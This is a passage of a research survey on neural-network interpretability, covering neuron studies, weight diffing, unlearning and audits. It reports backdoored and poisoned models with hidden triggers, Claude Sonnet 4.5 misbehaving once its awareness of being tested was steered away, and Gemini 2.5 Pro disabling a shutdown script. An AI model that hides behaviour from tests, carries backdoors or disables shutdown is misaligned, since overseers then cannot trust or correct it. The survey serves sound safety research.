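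where D measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from their normal values. If ablating the head moves them by 0.100 and keeping only the described part moves them by 0.023, the description explains 77% of the head's effect. The actual figure, over a large sample of web text, was 76.9%. That is unusually complete for a single role, because most claims about components cover only a narrow set of prompts. The researchers admit that the head also relies on something other than the directions that stand for output tokens, and that they don't know how the corresponding heads work in larger models.

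Head 10.7 is also one of the heads that can look like backups in an ablation experiment, because they have less to suppress once another head is removed. McDougall and colleagues estimated that copy suppression explains 39% of the apparent compensation on one narrow task.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Understanding a curve detector or a suppression head did not give anyone a practical tool. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, who also studied the neuron that adds "John", tested whether ordinary MLP neurons could do jobs for which researchers usually train something new.

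A single neuron can be used to detect harmful text by flagging any passage where its activation is high. It can also be used for steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the model towards some behaviour. The neuron's output vector can serve for this because adding it has the same effect as making the neuron more active. The usual methods for detection and steering require labelled examples or a trained autoencoder. Using a neuron requires neither, but someone has to find the right one among hundreds of thousands.

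Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose the neurons, using the passages that activate each neuron most, an automated description, and a list of words that the neuron's output vector favours. The word list is what reveals the role of a neuron like the one for "John". The chosen neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at spotting harmful text, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. The chosen neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

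These results are only partial evidence against premise 2. They show that a single neuron can be useful, and that someone with no labelled examples can get a reasonable detector. But all three kinds of information used to choose the neurons came from general procedures, and a program did much of the choosing. The researchers added the decision to look at both a neuron's inputs and its output, a procedure others can now copy.

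### Comparing a model before and after further training

Companies usually adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller data set. This can introduce behaviour that users don't know about. Researchers study the problem by deliberately giving models flaws. Shone and Dunlap used three kinds of flawed model. The first kind has a backdoor, so it misbehaves only when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. The second was trained on a narrow kind of bad example and came to misbehave in general. The third picked up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits.

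A general procedure such as ablation needs a prompt that produces the behaviour, but an auditor looking for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem. Fine-tuning keeps the architecture, so neuron 500 in layer 12 of the new model has an exact counterpart in the old one, and a program can list the neurons that changed the most. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so a description of an original neuron can still help interpret the changed one. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap also built methods to find them from the weights.

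Unlearning is training that aims to make a model forget hazardous knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Anthropic examined 23 public models that had been through it. Their accuracy on the standard multiple-choice test had dropped towards guessing, which suggested that they had forgotten. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a second test, which compared the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had got right before unlearning.

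That second test can be run on any model without examining its neurons, and it was enough to show that the knowledge was still there. The neurons helped explain why it didn't appear in the models' answers. With the methods that scored best on the standard test, certain neurons stayed quiet on other text but became 20 to 100 times more active on text about the forbidden topic, which added noise that disrupted the answer. With several other methods, the models seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the output. In some models, restoring a small group of changed neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen ones did almost nothing.

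The explanation is useful because the two mechanisms call for different remedies, and test scores alone don't show which one is present. But Infobae points out that the study didn't measure whether any of these models could help someone do real harm.

### A language model that reads weights

Human researchers spent months on the curve detectors. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post in which a language model did similar work in a single session. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as plain numbers and asked it what the networks did. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that the model worked out from the weights alone that one network had learned to play the video game Pong.

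They also asked Astra to repair networks. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, tends to repeat itself on maths problems. It reached the limit of 32,768 tokens in 85 of the first 96 test answers, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report. Astra worked in Python and could run the model in up to 50 rounds. It traced the loops to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 add to the residual stream, then weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. The model's score on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The repair reduced the looping without teaching the model any maths. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

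A general method can also stop the loops. In *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), gradient descent, the ordinary way of training a network, produced a different edit in nine minutes on one chip, using 7,111 of the model's own answers. This edit changes 4,096 weights in the first three layers, and its smallest version changes only 140. When answers were limited to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, Astra's edit rarely ended the loops, and adding it to the trained edit brought no improvement, but the two edits complement each other at the original length limit.

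The trained edit adds almost the same vector at every token near the bottom of the network, while Astra's edit acts in the middle of the network and adds an amount that depends on the text. Either edit can reduce the looping, so a successful repair is poor evidence that someone has found the cause. As Hu and colleagues warn, an intervention can distinguish between competing explanations only if they predict different results.

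#### What the Turing Institute found

Some of the excitement about the blog post came from the idea that language models can understand weights directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) spent three days at the Alan Turing Institute testing what information Astra was using. They showed it four game-playing networks three times each, and it named the right game all 12 times. When they shuffled the weights, it did no better than guessing, so it had been using the weights.

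But most of what it used was easy to see. The networks take in a ten-by-ten board, with a separate copy for each kind of object, so every weight in the first layer belongs to one square and one kind of object. If an object never appears on a square during training, the weights for it there keep their small starting values. A few lines of code can plot the sizes of these weights, and the plot for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, shows the paddle's row at the bottom.

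To test whether Astra could go further, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment. In one, a version of Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes and the player hits them by choosing to do nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it wrongly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. One of the three runs worked out that these actions must do something other than move the player, because the player never leaves the row. The other two described the targets as things to catch. Overall, Astra reliably recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed how the game works.

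Networks that Astra itself had written were much easier to read. Asked for a network that plays Breakout, it can produce all 20,486 weights in a single reply. In the network from the MIT post, only 815 of them are not zero. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, separately, to translate one of these networks into a Python program without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Both models also gave the same account of the parts, which matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the network:

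- two units track which way the ball is moving
- four units predict the column where it will land
- the second layer moves the paddle towards that column

Nothing in the network depends on the bricks. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes to produce this complete description of every unit in use. But the result is weak evidence about trained networks, because a network that learns the game by ordinary training uses nearly all of its weights, and its units rarely switch cleanly on and off.

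Goworek and colleagues also tested Astra on auditing by giving it the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters, one of which produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared, and asking which one was poisoned. Astra had no code to run. It picked the right model 10 times out of 10 when the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training, and 7 times out of 10 when they came only at the end. Random guessing would do at least as well as 7 out of 10 about 17% of the time.

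In a harder test, it chose between two adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour), one of which made the model lie or run a scam. It was right 23 times out of 32, and random guessing would do at least that well only 1% of the time. It did no better than chance when one of the adapters contained a hidden trigger. It did not identify the trigger or describe the bad behaviour in any of these tests. The original post's results were similar. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude, reports that Astra failed in all four attempts to identify which small model had learned to flatter its users when it had only the weights. When it also had a tool for studying attention, it succeeded on all three pairs of models.

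Astra's training may be part of the explanation. Fazl Barez, the first author of the survey cited earlier, told Hindustan Times that its abilities probably emerged only because it had learned from experiments people had already done. Goworek and colleagues cite a similar comment from Neel Nanda, who described the work as a model doing old-school interpretability research surprisingly well.

If that is right, it blurs the distinction that premise 2 depends on. An AI agent with a fixed set of instructions fits the definition of a general procedure. Once such agents do close study well, close study becomes one of the general procedures, which makes premise 2 true almost automatically. Evidence from November 2026 suggests that they are already good at interpreting tidy networks that contain a program, but still far from good at interpreting the weights of ordinary trained networks. They do much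 better when they can run the network and use other tools, as Tigges and colleagues' agents could.

### Components that matter less than they seem

Close study can also mislead, most often by making a component look more important than it is. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind tested this on image classifiers. Some neurons in these networks respond almost entirely to one class of image, such as cats. The team measured this with an index that compares a neuron's average activation on its favourite class with its average on all the others:

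selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

Many researchers had assumed that easily interpreted neurons, such as one whose activation averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else, accounted for much of a network's performance. Morcos and colleagues deleted neurons and found that the easily interpreted ones were no more important than the rest. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* reported that the network's performance changed little without them. The team concluded that researchers should try to explain all the neurons, including the confusing ones.

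A weakness of this result is that overall accuracy averages over every class. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, and deleting one neuron cuts its accuracy on cats from 80% to 30%. Its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Later the same year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that deleting a single unit barely affected overall accuracy but badly damaged accuracy on particular classes. An important neuron can also look unnecessary if other units compensate when it is deleted. So the earlier 2018 work doesn't show that cat neurons do nothing, only that a neuron's being easy to describe is no evidence that the network depends on it.

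A more recent case is about uniqueness. Several papers have reported that a small number of neurons are responsible for some behaviour of a language model, and one identified "hallucination neurons", which supposedly detect and help to cause made-up answers. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated this analysis on two models from Google's Gemma family. Each model answered thousands of questions ten times, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using the activity of 348,160 neurons, with a penalty that pushed it to use as few neurons as possible.

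The classifier used between two and nine neurons. On biomedical questions, it ranked a wrong answer above a right one about 97% of the time with Gemma 3 4B, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% on general trivia and 63% on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Silencing the chosen neurons had a small but statistically significant effect. On trivia, the share of correct answers fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. One might expect this share to rise if the neurons caused false answers, but the classifier could also choose neurons that signal a correct answer.

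Other neurons would have worked just as well as the ones the method selected. Of the 22 neurons it selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron it left out. The penalty makes the choice between such neurons almost arbitrary. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The usual penalty is the sum of the weights, which is 1 whether A has all the weight or each neuron has half, so it doesn't favor sharing the weight. Real neurons are never exactly the same, so small random differences in the data determine which one is selected. A penalty on the squares of the weights would favor sharing, since 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5 while 1² is 1.

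When Cavus and colleagues switched to the squared penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons were still among the top choices. When they refitted the first classifier on random resamples of the same data, two lists of neurons typically shared about half to two-thirds of their members. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions, although classifiers trained on one set still did better than guessing on the others. So the models carry information about whether an answer is made up, and a handful of neurons is enough to read it, but the published list is one of many that would work. Labelling one of these neurons a "hallucination neuron" in a catalogue would give it a role that it shares with many others. Close study corrected this, because the researchers found the problem only by checking the output of a general procedure against alternatives.

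### How researchers chose the components

The studies that added the most explained how a component gets its result as well as when it is active. Their explanations were detailed enough to test by building the component or by keeping only the part that had been explained. Labels and ablation scores don't contain that information, so premise 2 fails for at least some components, as long as "worth knowing" includes how the network computes its output. For someone who needs only a detector or a repair, the procedures did nearly as well and sometimes better.

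In all these cases, though, a person or a program picked the components first. The curve detectors stood out because their pictures were clear. Head 10.7, one of 144 heads in a very small model, had a surprising negative score in an earlier analysis. Shone and Dunlap searched for neurons that matched a topic or that fine-tuning had changed. Cavus and colleagues' classifier chose a few neurons from hundreds of thousands. General procedures usually identified the component, and close study then explained it.

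Researchers tend to choose components that stand out on some measurement, so it is risky to generalise from the successes. If only one neuron in 100 were worth close study, and researchers were good at spotting the promising ones, the published cases would look much as they do now. Someone who concluded from them that every neuron deserves a month of work would be wrong about 99 in 100. It could also be a mistake to study only the components that look promising. The dormant backups that Gong and colleagues studied don't stand out on any measurement of the intact model. If there are many important components like that, researchers will keep missing them, and only a survey that covers the rest could show how many there are.

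## What only a complete survey could provide

Knowing that a neuron is the only one of its kind requires checking all the others. Premise 3 of the redundancy argument, that nothing worth knowing requires covering all the components, is therefore false if taken literally. But a program can do the checking, so a defender of the premise only has to claim that nobody needs a description of every component. Whether that is true depends on what people want full coverage for.

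### What surveys have found

Networks that differ only in their random starting point can end up with different components, as the modular addition networks did. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens to neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They ran five versions of GPT2-medium, each with 98,304 neurons and its own random start, on 100 million tokens. For every neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations followed its own most closely, which takes about 39 billion comparisons.

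The best of 98,304 matches will look fairly good by luck alone. To correct for this, they repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons in place of real ones and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average best match with real neurons − average best match with random mixtures

A neuron whose best matches average 0.75 among real neurons and 0.2 among mixtures has an excess of 0.55. "Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and 1,253 neurons passed, about 1.3%. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and about 4% in GPT2-small. The paper takes these low shares as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. But a neuron can have a clear role without a counterpart in other networks, as a modular addition neuron with frequency 42 does when no other copy of the network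 uses that frequency.

Rather than read all 98,304 neurons, the researchers read many of the universal ones, noticed recurring types and wrote several hundred automated tests for them. Many neurons activate on a single word or word fragment. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, and 18 of the 26 letters have at least one universal neuron of this kind. One neuron seemed to depend only on whether the previous token contained a comma. Reading it gave the researchers the idea of shifting all their tests by one token, and the shifted tests found many more neurons that respond to the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6.

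Their most surprising discovery came from sorting neurons by the size of their weights. Training penalises large weights, so they expected neurons with large weights to be doing something important. Most turned out to be uninteresting, but the neuron with the 15th largest weights had less direct effect on the relative scores of tokens than any other neuron in the model. It works through the rescaling step just before the model scores the possible next tokens. The neuron adds a long vector in a direction that hardly any token uses, and rescaling then shrinks everything else in the stream. This brings the scores closer together without changing their order, which makes the model less certain. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second, but if both scores halve, it is only 2.7 times as likely.

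Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the effect by artificially increasing the neuron's activation. They also found a neuron in the layer below that makes the model more certain and has an output vector pointing in almost the opposite direction. But increasing the first neuron's activation also made the model more certain in some cases, so the full mechanism is probably more complicated.

A random sample of 500 neurons would have had a 0.5% chance of including that neuron. Sampling is enough to estimate proportions, such as the share of neurons with one main meaning, but it is a poor way to find rare or extreme cases, or pairs of neurons that work against each other. Finding those requires measuring every neuron, though not reading about each one.

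A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons become more common during training and mostly stay universal. Setting them to zero changed the model's predictions noticeably, while setting all the other neurons to zero changed them very little. If this result held generally, researchers could use a survey to identify which neurons they could ignore. But the result is hard to reconcile with the 23-model study, in which even the largest Gemma 3 model needed more than a fifth of its neurons on each token.

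#### Reading every attention head

In a smaller survey, someone did read about every component. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. They trained one autoencoder per layer on the joined-up outputs of its 12 heads, so each learned feature is a vector with 12 segments, one for each head. They then calculated how much of the feature belongs to each head:

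head's share = length of its segment / total length of all 12 segments

If one segment has length 3 and the other eleven have length 0.1, the head with the longest segment has a share of 3/4.1, or 73%. For each head, one of the researchers read the ten features with the highest shares, for 1,440 readings in all. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

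They checked one of these without using the autoencoder. Head 10.2 seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to complete web addresses. Ablating it hurt performance on both tasks more than ablating any other head in layer 10. The 90% figure still depends on the reader's judgement in the other cases. A reader who misses what two features have in common, as people did for years with the cat-and-car neuron, will count one job as two.

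The survey also helped explain why GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, which had long been a puzzle. Language models have several induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. After "A B … A", such a head attends to the earlier "B" and makes it more likely to come next. The features suggested that 5.1 specialises in longer matches. On random repeated sequences, its attention to the right token rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 once at least two tokens matched, while 5.5's was already 0.7 with one. Kissane and colleagues then took real text with longer matches and changed it so that only one token matched. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43.

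That finding required reading about two heads, which other researchers had already identified as induction heads. Reading about the other 142 produced the 90% estimate and a rough map of the layers. Early heads mostly deal with particular words and syntax, middle ones with more abstract ideas, and the last layer mostly with grammar again. A random sample of 50 heads would have estimated the 90% figure to within about seven percentage points. The same paper clarified that GPT-2 small tracks the repeated name in the sentence about Mary and John by whether it came before or after "and". That result came from ablating the features of particular layers one at a time and didn't require the head-by-head survey.

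### Whether each explanation makes the next one easier

Cammarata's jigsaw argument is that each explanation constrains the others, which makes them easier to find. In thezvi's summary, he advises researchers to solve the whole puzzle and then measure the area they care about, rather than search unexplained neurons for a vague concept like deception. Cammarata expects the parts behind deceptive behaviour to have a fine structure that people will struggle to find without looking. He also concludes that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that highly speculative.

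Some small-scale evidence supports mutual constraint. Researchers could make sense of the weights of the curve detectors in InceptionV1 only because they already knew that the previous layer contained detectors for lines at various angles. Similarly, if the strongest inputs to the cat-and-car neuron come from detectors of slanting lines that meet at a point, "V shape" becomes a much more plausible interpretation than "cats or cars".

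Explaining a whole network can take less time than explaining one part of it, if the hard neurons become easier once others are known. Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons, and 100 of them are involved in deception. If each of the 100 takes 1,000 minutes to explain in isolation, they take 100,000 minutes in total. If the other 9,900 take five minutes each, and knowing them cuts the time for each hard neuron to ten minutes, explaining the whole network takes only 50,500 minutes. If knowing them cuts that time only to 600 minutes, the whole network takes 109,500 minutes, and explaining the 100 alone is faster.

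Even in the favourable case, most of the help might come from a few strongly connected neighbours. If 20 neighbours were enough for each of the 100 hard neurons, explaining the neighbours (up to 2,000 in total) and then the hard neurons would take at most 11,000 minutes. Starting from the neurons of interest and working outwards would then be far faster than covering everything, so mutual constraint could be real without justifying a complete catalogue.

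An experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would take a few hundred neurons in a model whose other neurons already have descriptions, and have AI agents describe them afresh with

- no other descriptions
- descriptions of the 20 most strongly connected neurons
- descriptions of a random tenth, a random half, or all of the other neurons
- all the other descriptions, but attached to the wrong neurons

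They would score the new descriptions on unseen text and record how much computing the agents used. If the strong version of the claim is right, scores should keep rising, or computing use should keep falling, up to full coverage. If looking things up on request is good enough, the gains should stop after the 20 neighbours. The mismatched descriptions would show whether agents benefit merely from seeing more examples of what neurons tend to do. Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't measure how much easier the later ones were to describe.

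Wrong explanations also constrain the explanations of neighbouring components. If 3% of descriptions are wrong and each new one relies on 20 others, there is a 46% chance that at least one of those 20 is wrong. In a crossword, people notice mistakes because the letters conflict, but descriptions of neurons are often much looser. "Related to sea travel" is compatible with almost any neighbouring description, so a mistake can survive for a long time.

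### Showing that something is absent

Finding a neuron for fraud takes one successful search, but showing that a network has no hidden dangerous capability seems to require a complete list of its features. This approach is called enumerative safety. *Critiques of Interpretability*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes it as analysing every feature in a model to detect dangerous elements.

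A useful list of what a model represents would also have to include when each representation is active, because even harmless models need concepts for harmful things. For example, a model has to represent lying to follow a detective novel. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports that Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, learned features for deception, power seeking and unsafe code, and that changing them affected the model's outputs in the expected ways. The paper nevertheless doesn't treat the existence of these features as a reason to change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

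The list would have to be extremely accurate too. Suppose 97% of descriptions are right. Cammarata gives about that figure for the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures, in small samples and counting only strong activations, so it is generous as a rate of correct descriptions. If a behaviour uses 100 components and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 descriptions are right is

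0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. For a behaviour that uses 200 components, as verb agreement did in Llama 3.1 8B, it is about 0.2%. To have a 95% chance of getting all 100 right, 99.95% of descriptions would have to be right.

Errors probably aren't independent. If they all fell on the same few behaviours, as many as 97% of behaviours could have perfect descriptions. But hidden behaviours are the most likely to have flawed descriptions, because text that triggers them is rare and the descriptions mostly come from common text.

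An auditor may not need every description to be correct, though. Suppose three of the 100 components have roles that would look suspicious. The chance that at least one of the three has a correct description is 1 − 0.03³, which is more than 99.99%, so a catalogue with many errors can still provide leads. The auditor would also have to deal with false alarms. If one in 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons has a description that mentions lying or secrecy, about 307 neurons would be flagged, and nearly all of them could be flagged because people write about these subjects. An AI agent could investigate that many neurons quite easily.

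This use does depend on full coverage, because a search of the descriptions can't return a neuron that has no description. But a program could write the descriptions and search them, so a person would only have to read the results.

### Harmless parts that combine

Neel Nanda objects that accurate descriptions of each neuron may still leave out what the neurons do together. In a deliberately silly example that Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects might serve a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is also active. Nobody reading either neuron's description would suspect this.

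A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a harmless token has a score of 1.5, and the pointed-object neuron and the sock neuron each add 1 to the score of a harmful token. Then the harmful token scores

- 0 with neither neuron active
- 1 with either one active
- 2 with both active

The model chooses it only in the last case. Ablating or activating neurons one at a time in other texts would never reveal the problem. Testing pairs would reveal it, but GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. At the 4.6 cents Transluce paid to describe one neuron, describing every pair would cost about $2.2 billion. GPT-2 XL also has about 4.8 quadrillion groups of three neurons.

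The best reply is that a combination can only matter if something in the network responds to it, and this leaves traces in the weights. In the example, both output vectors point towards the harmful token, so catalogue entries that include each neuron's output vector would show the connection. In a more complicated plan, some later neuron would have to detect pointed objects and socks together, and that neuron would have its own entry. Cammarata rejected the car-and-dog circuit on the same grounds. An auditor could trace connections backwards from the output instead of testing billions of pairs. This only works if the catalogue describes the neuron that detects the combination, so complete coverage is a real advantage here.

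The reply is less convincing when many neurons each contribute a little to the effect. If 300 neurons each add 0.01 to the harmful token's score, together they add 3, but no single entry stands out. A language model can also carry out a plan over many steps by writing notes and reading them later. In that case, part of the combination is in the text and not in any activation. CeSIA similarly argues that risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than from individual features.

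### Inputs nobody has tried

The quality of a description also depends on the texts used to produce it. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire's two studies of neurons had used. The post argues that the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so researchers should test descriptions on unusual inputs, such as random strings of words, prompts that try to break a model's safety training, system prompts, and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. It also usefully proposes that a description should at least predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

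Even a large sample of ordinary text gives limited assurance about rare events. If an event never occurs in 10 billion randomly chosen tokens, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3 in 10 billion. A service that processes a trillion tokens a day could still see it up to 300 times daily. This calculation also assumes that new text resembles the sample, but someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that ordinary text doesn't contain. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases, so a randomly chosen one will almost certainly not appear in any given collection of text.

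The input synthesis test by Tigges and colleagues is a partial answer, because it shows that their descriptions apply beyond the collected text. But the test looks for more of what a description already mentions, so it would probably miss a trigger unrelated to the description.

Researchers can also change activations directly, without finding the right text. The *Neuron Persona Library* does this for every neuron in several models. It shows which layers contain the neurons that can make a model claim to be someone else, even if no ordinary prompt would push those neurons so far. But it tests the models with a single question and changes one neuron at a time. Testing every pair of the 442,368 neurons, with each neuron pushed up or down, would take about 391 billion replies.

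### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

An explanation based on a network's weights can, in principle, cover every input, because the weights stay the same whatever the input. Gross and colleagues attempted this with small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Each of their proofs consists of a calculation on the weights and an argument that the result can never be higher than the network's true accuracy.

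The first shortcut shows how understanding makes a proof shorter. The network's attention head takes an attention-weighted average of what it copies from the four positions, and an average can't be worse than its worst term. So if the network gets 50, 20, 20, 10 right, and also 50, 35, 35, 10 and a few similar lists, it must get 50, 20, 35, 10 right. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers, which reduces the work from the order of 64⁴ to 64³.

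The amount each proof leaves unexplained was measured by counting the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation was correct. For the proof that tries every input, this is 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion.

| Proof | Numbers left unexplained | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
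| Try every input | about 1 billion | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | about 16,000 | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole interpretation | about 8,000 | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Same, without combining related terms | about 8,000 | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last row shows the effect of knowing that two parts of the network depend on the same number. Suppose one part adds 1 to the right answer's margin when that number is large and subtracts 1 when it is small, while the other does the opposite. The total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −2, which can't happen because the number can't be large and small at once. Someone who knows that the parts share the number can combine them before taking the worst case. Doing this where it applied doubled the guarantee without making the proof noticeably longer.

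In effect, these proofs ablate whatever the explanation leaves out, using the worst possible values instead of zeros or averages. Suppose a network has 100 small irregularities, each adding or subtracting 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but the worst case is 1. With 10,000 irregularities, the typical total is 1 and the worst case is 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, and suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

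Completeness matters more in a proof about a network than in a list of labels, because the proof has to allow for every part that nobody has explained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes using such proofs to test mechanistic explanations obtained by any other method. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum performance. This could be used to compare two catalogues of the same network, with the better one giving a higher guarantee for the same amount of computing.

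But the proofs for the small transformers didn't use a catalogue of components. The network has one attention head and no neurons, and the most useful fact about it was that larger numbers get more attention. This pattern was spread across a whole table of weights and was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. The guarantees tended to be tighter in networks where it was more dominant. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insights.

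A proof also requires an exact definition of the property being proved. Picking the largest of four numbers has an exact definition, so a program can check every answer. Nobody has yet defined deceiving a user that precisely, and without such a definition, even a perfect explanation of every component could not be turned into a proof that a model never deceives users.

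## How researchers weigh the cost

According to Premise 4 of the redundancy argument, researchers should spend their effort on something else even if a complete catalogue would teach them something that the general procedures can't. Whether they should depends on what they want to achieve, how soon they need results, and the resources needed to describe a component and check the description. Researchers at the leading AI companies have disagreed openly about this since late 2025, but the argument is older.

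### A demand for results

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from late 2023, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he wanted a line of research either to prove useful for some task and get better at it over time, or to come with a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. He worried about work that did neither, but he still thought reverse-engineering networks was a reasonable bet for some of the field's resources.

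The dialogue also covered how much of a model's performance an explanation has to account for. Suppose a crude baseline, such as word frequencies, has a loss of 7, a strong model has a loss of 2, and an older, clearly weaker model has a loss of 2.1. The weaker model recovers (7 − 2.1)/(7 − 2), or 98%, of the strong model's advantage over the baseline. An explanation of the strong model that also recovers 98% could leave out everything the strong model does better, which may be the part that worries people, so the sceptics wanted explanations to recover about 99%. The best example anyone could offer was the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small, where a loose description recovered 77% and a more specific one only 30% to 40%.

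Neel Nanda, by contrast, doubted that 99% was necessary, because a stronger model's important advantages may come from a few crucial places. But he said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if it were necessary.

### The pragmatic position

Two years later, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted much of what Greenblatt had asked for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Its priority is now to make sure that the arrival of general, human-level AI goes well. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that such AI is two to five years away.

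One research team was disappointed with what attempts to interpret every component had achieved, including its own. Backup components hide the effects of ablations, and autoencoders fail to reproduce part of every activation, with no sign that this will change. Modern models also work through long series of steps and calls to other software, so there is much more to explain than a single prediction. The team wants the ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, but thinks that one more researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

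Their alternative starts with a goal that matters, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Researchers then choose a proxy task, an objective test on a present-day model that tracks progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including rewriting the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning, and use complicated methods only if those fail.

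Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic reduced this awareness with a steering vector. In its simplest form, the method takes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they look like a test, and subtracts a multiple α of the difference between their activations from the residual stream:

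v = h(test-like prompt) − h(ordinary prompt)

h′ = h − αv

With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The vector that worked best came from a single pair of prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did not beat it. The 8% is hard to interpret because changing a model's activations could itself cause misbehaviour. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so the result depended on the choice of vector. Still, the 0% figure was clearly misleading, and researchers found that out without describing any individual neurons.

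In the team's other main example, the researchers read the model's written reasoning and didn't use its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer due to shut down before the model had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looks like self-preservation, but the reasoning suggested the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to say the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

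### Learned features against simple probes

Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and its results with them are the most direct evidence for premise 4. One of their tests compared learned features with a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier one can build from activations:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation vector, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. A feature-based classifier replaces x with a few learned features. The team predicted that it would hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of text, because people could see what it relied on. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that this prediction was mostly false. Features also worked poorly for making models forget things. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott add in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that features did worse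 than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

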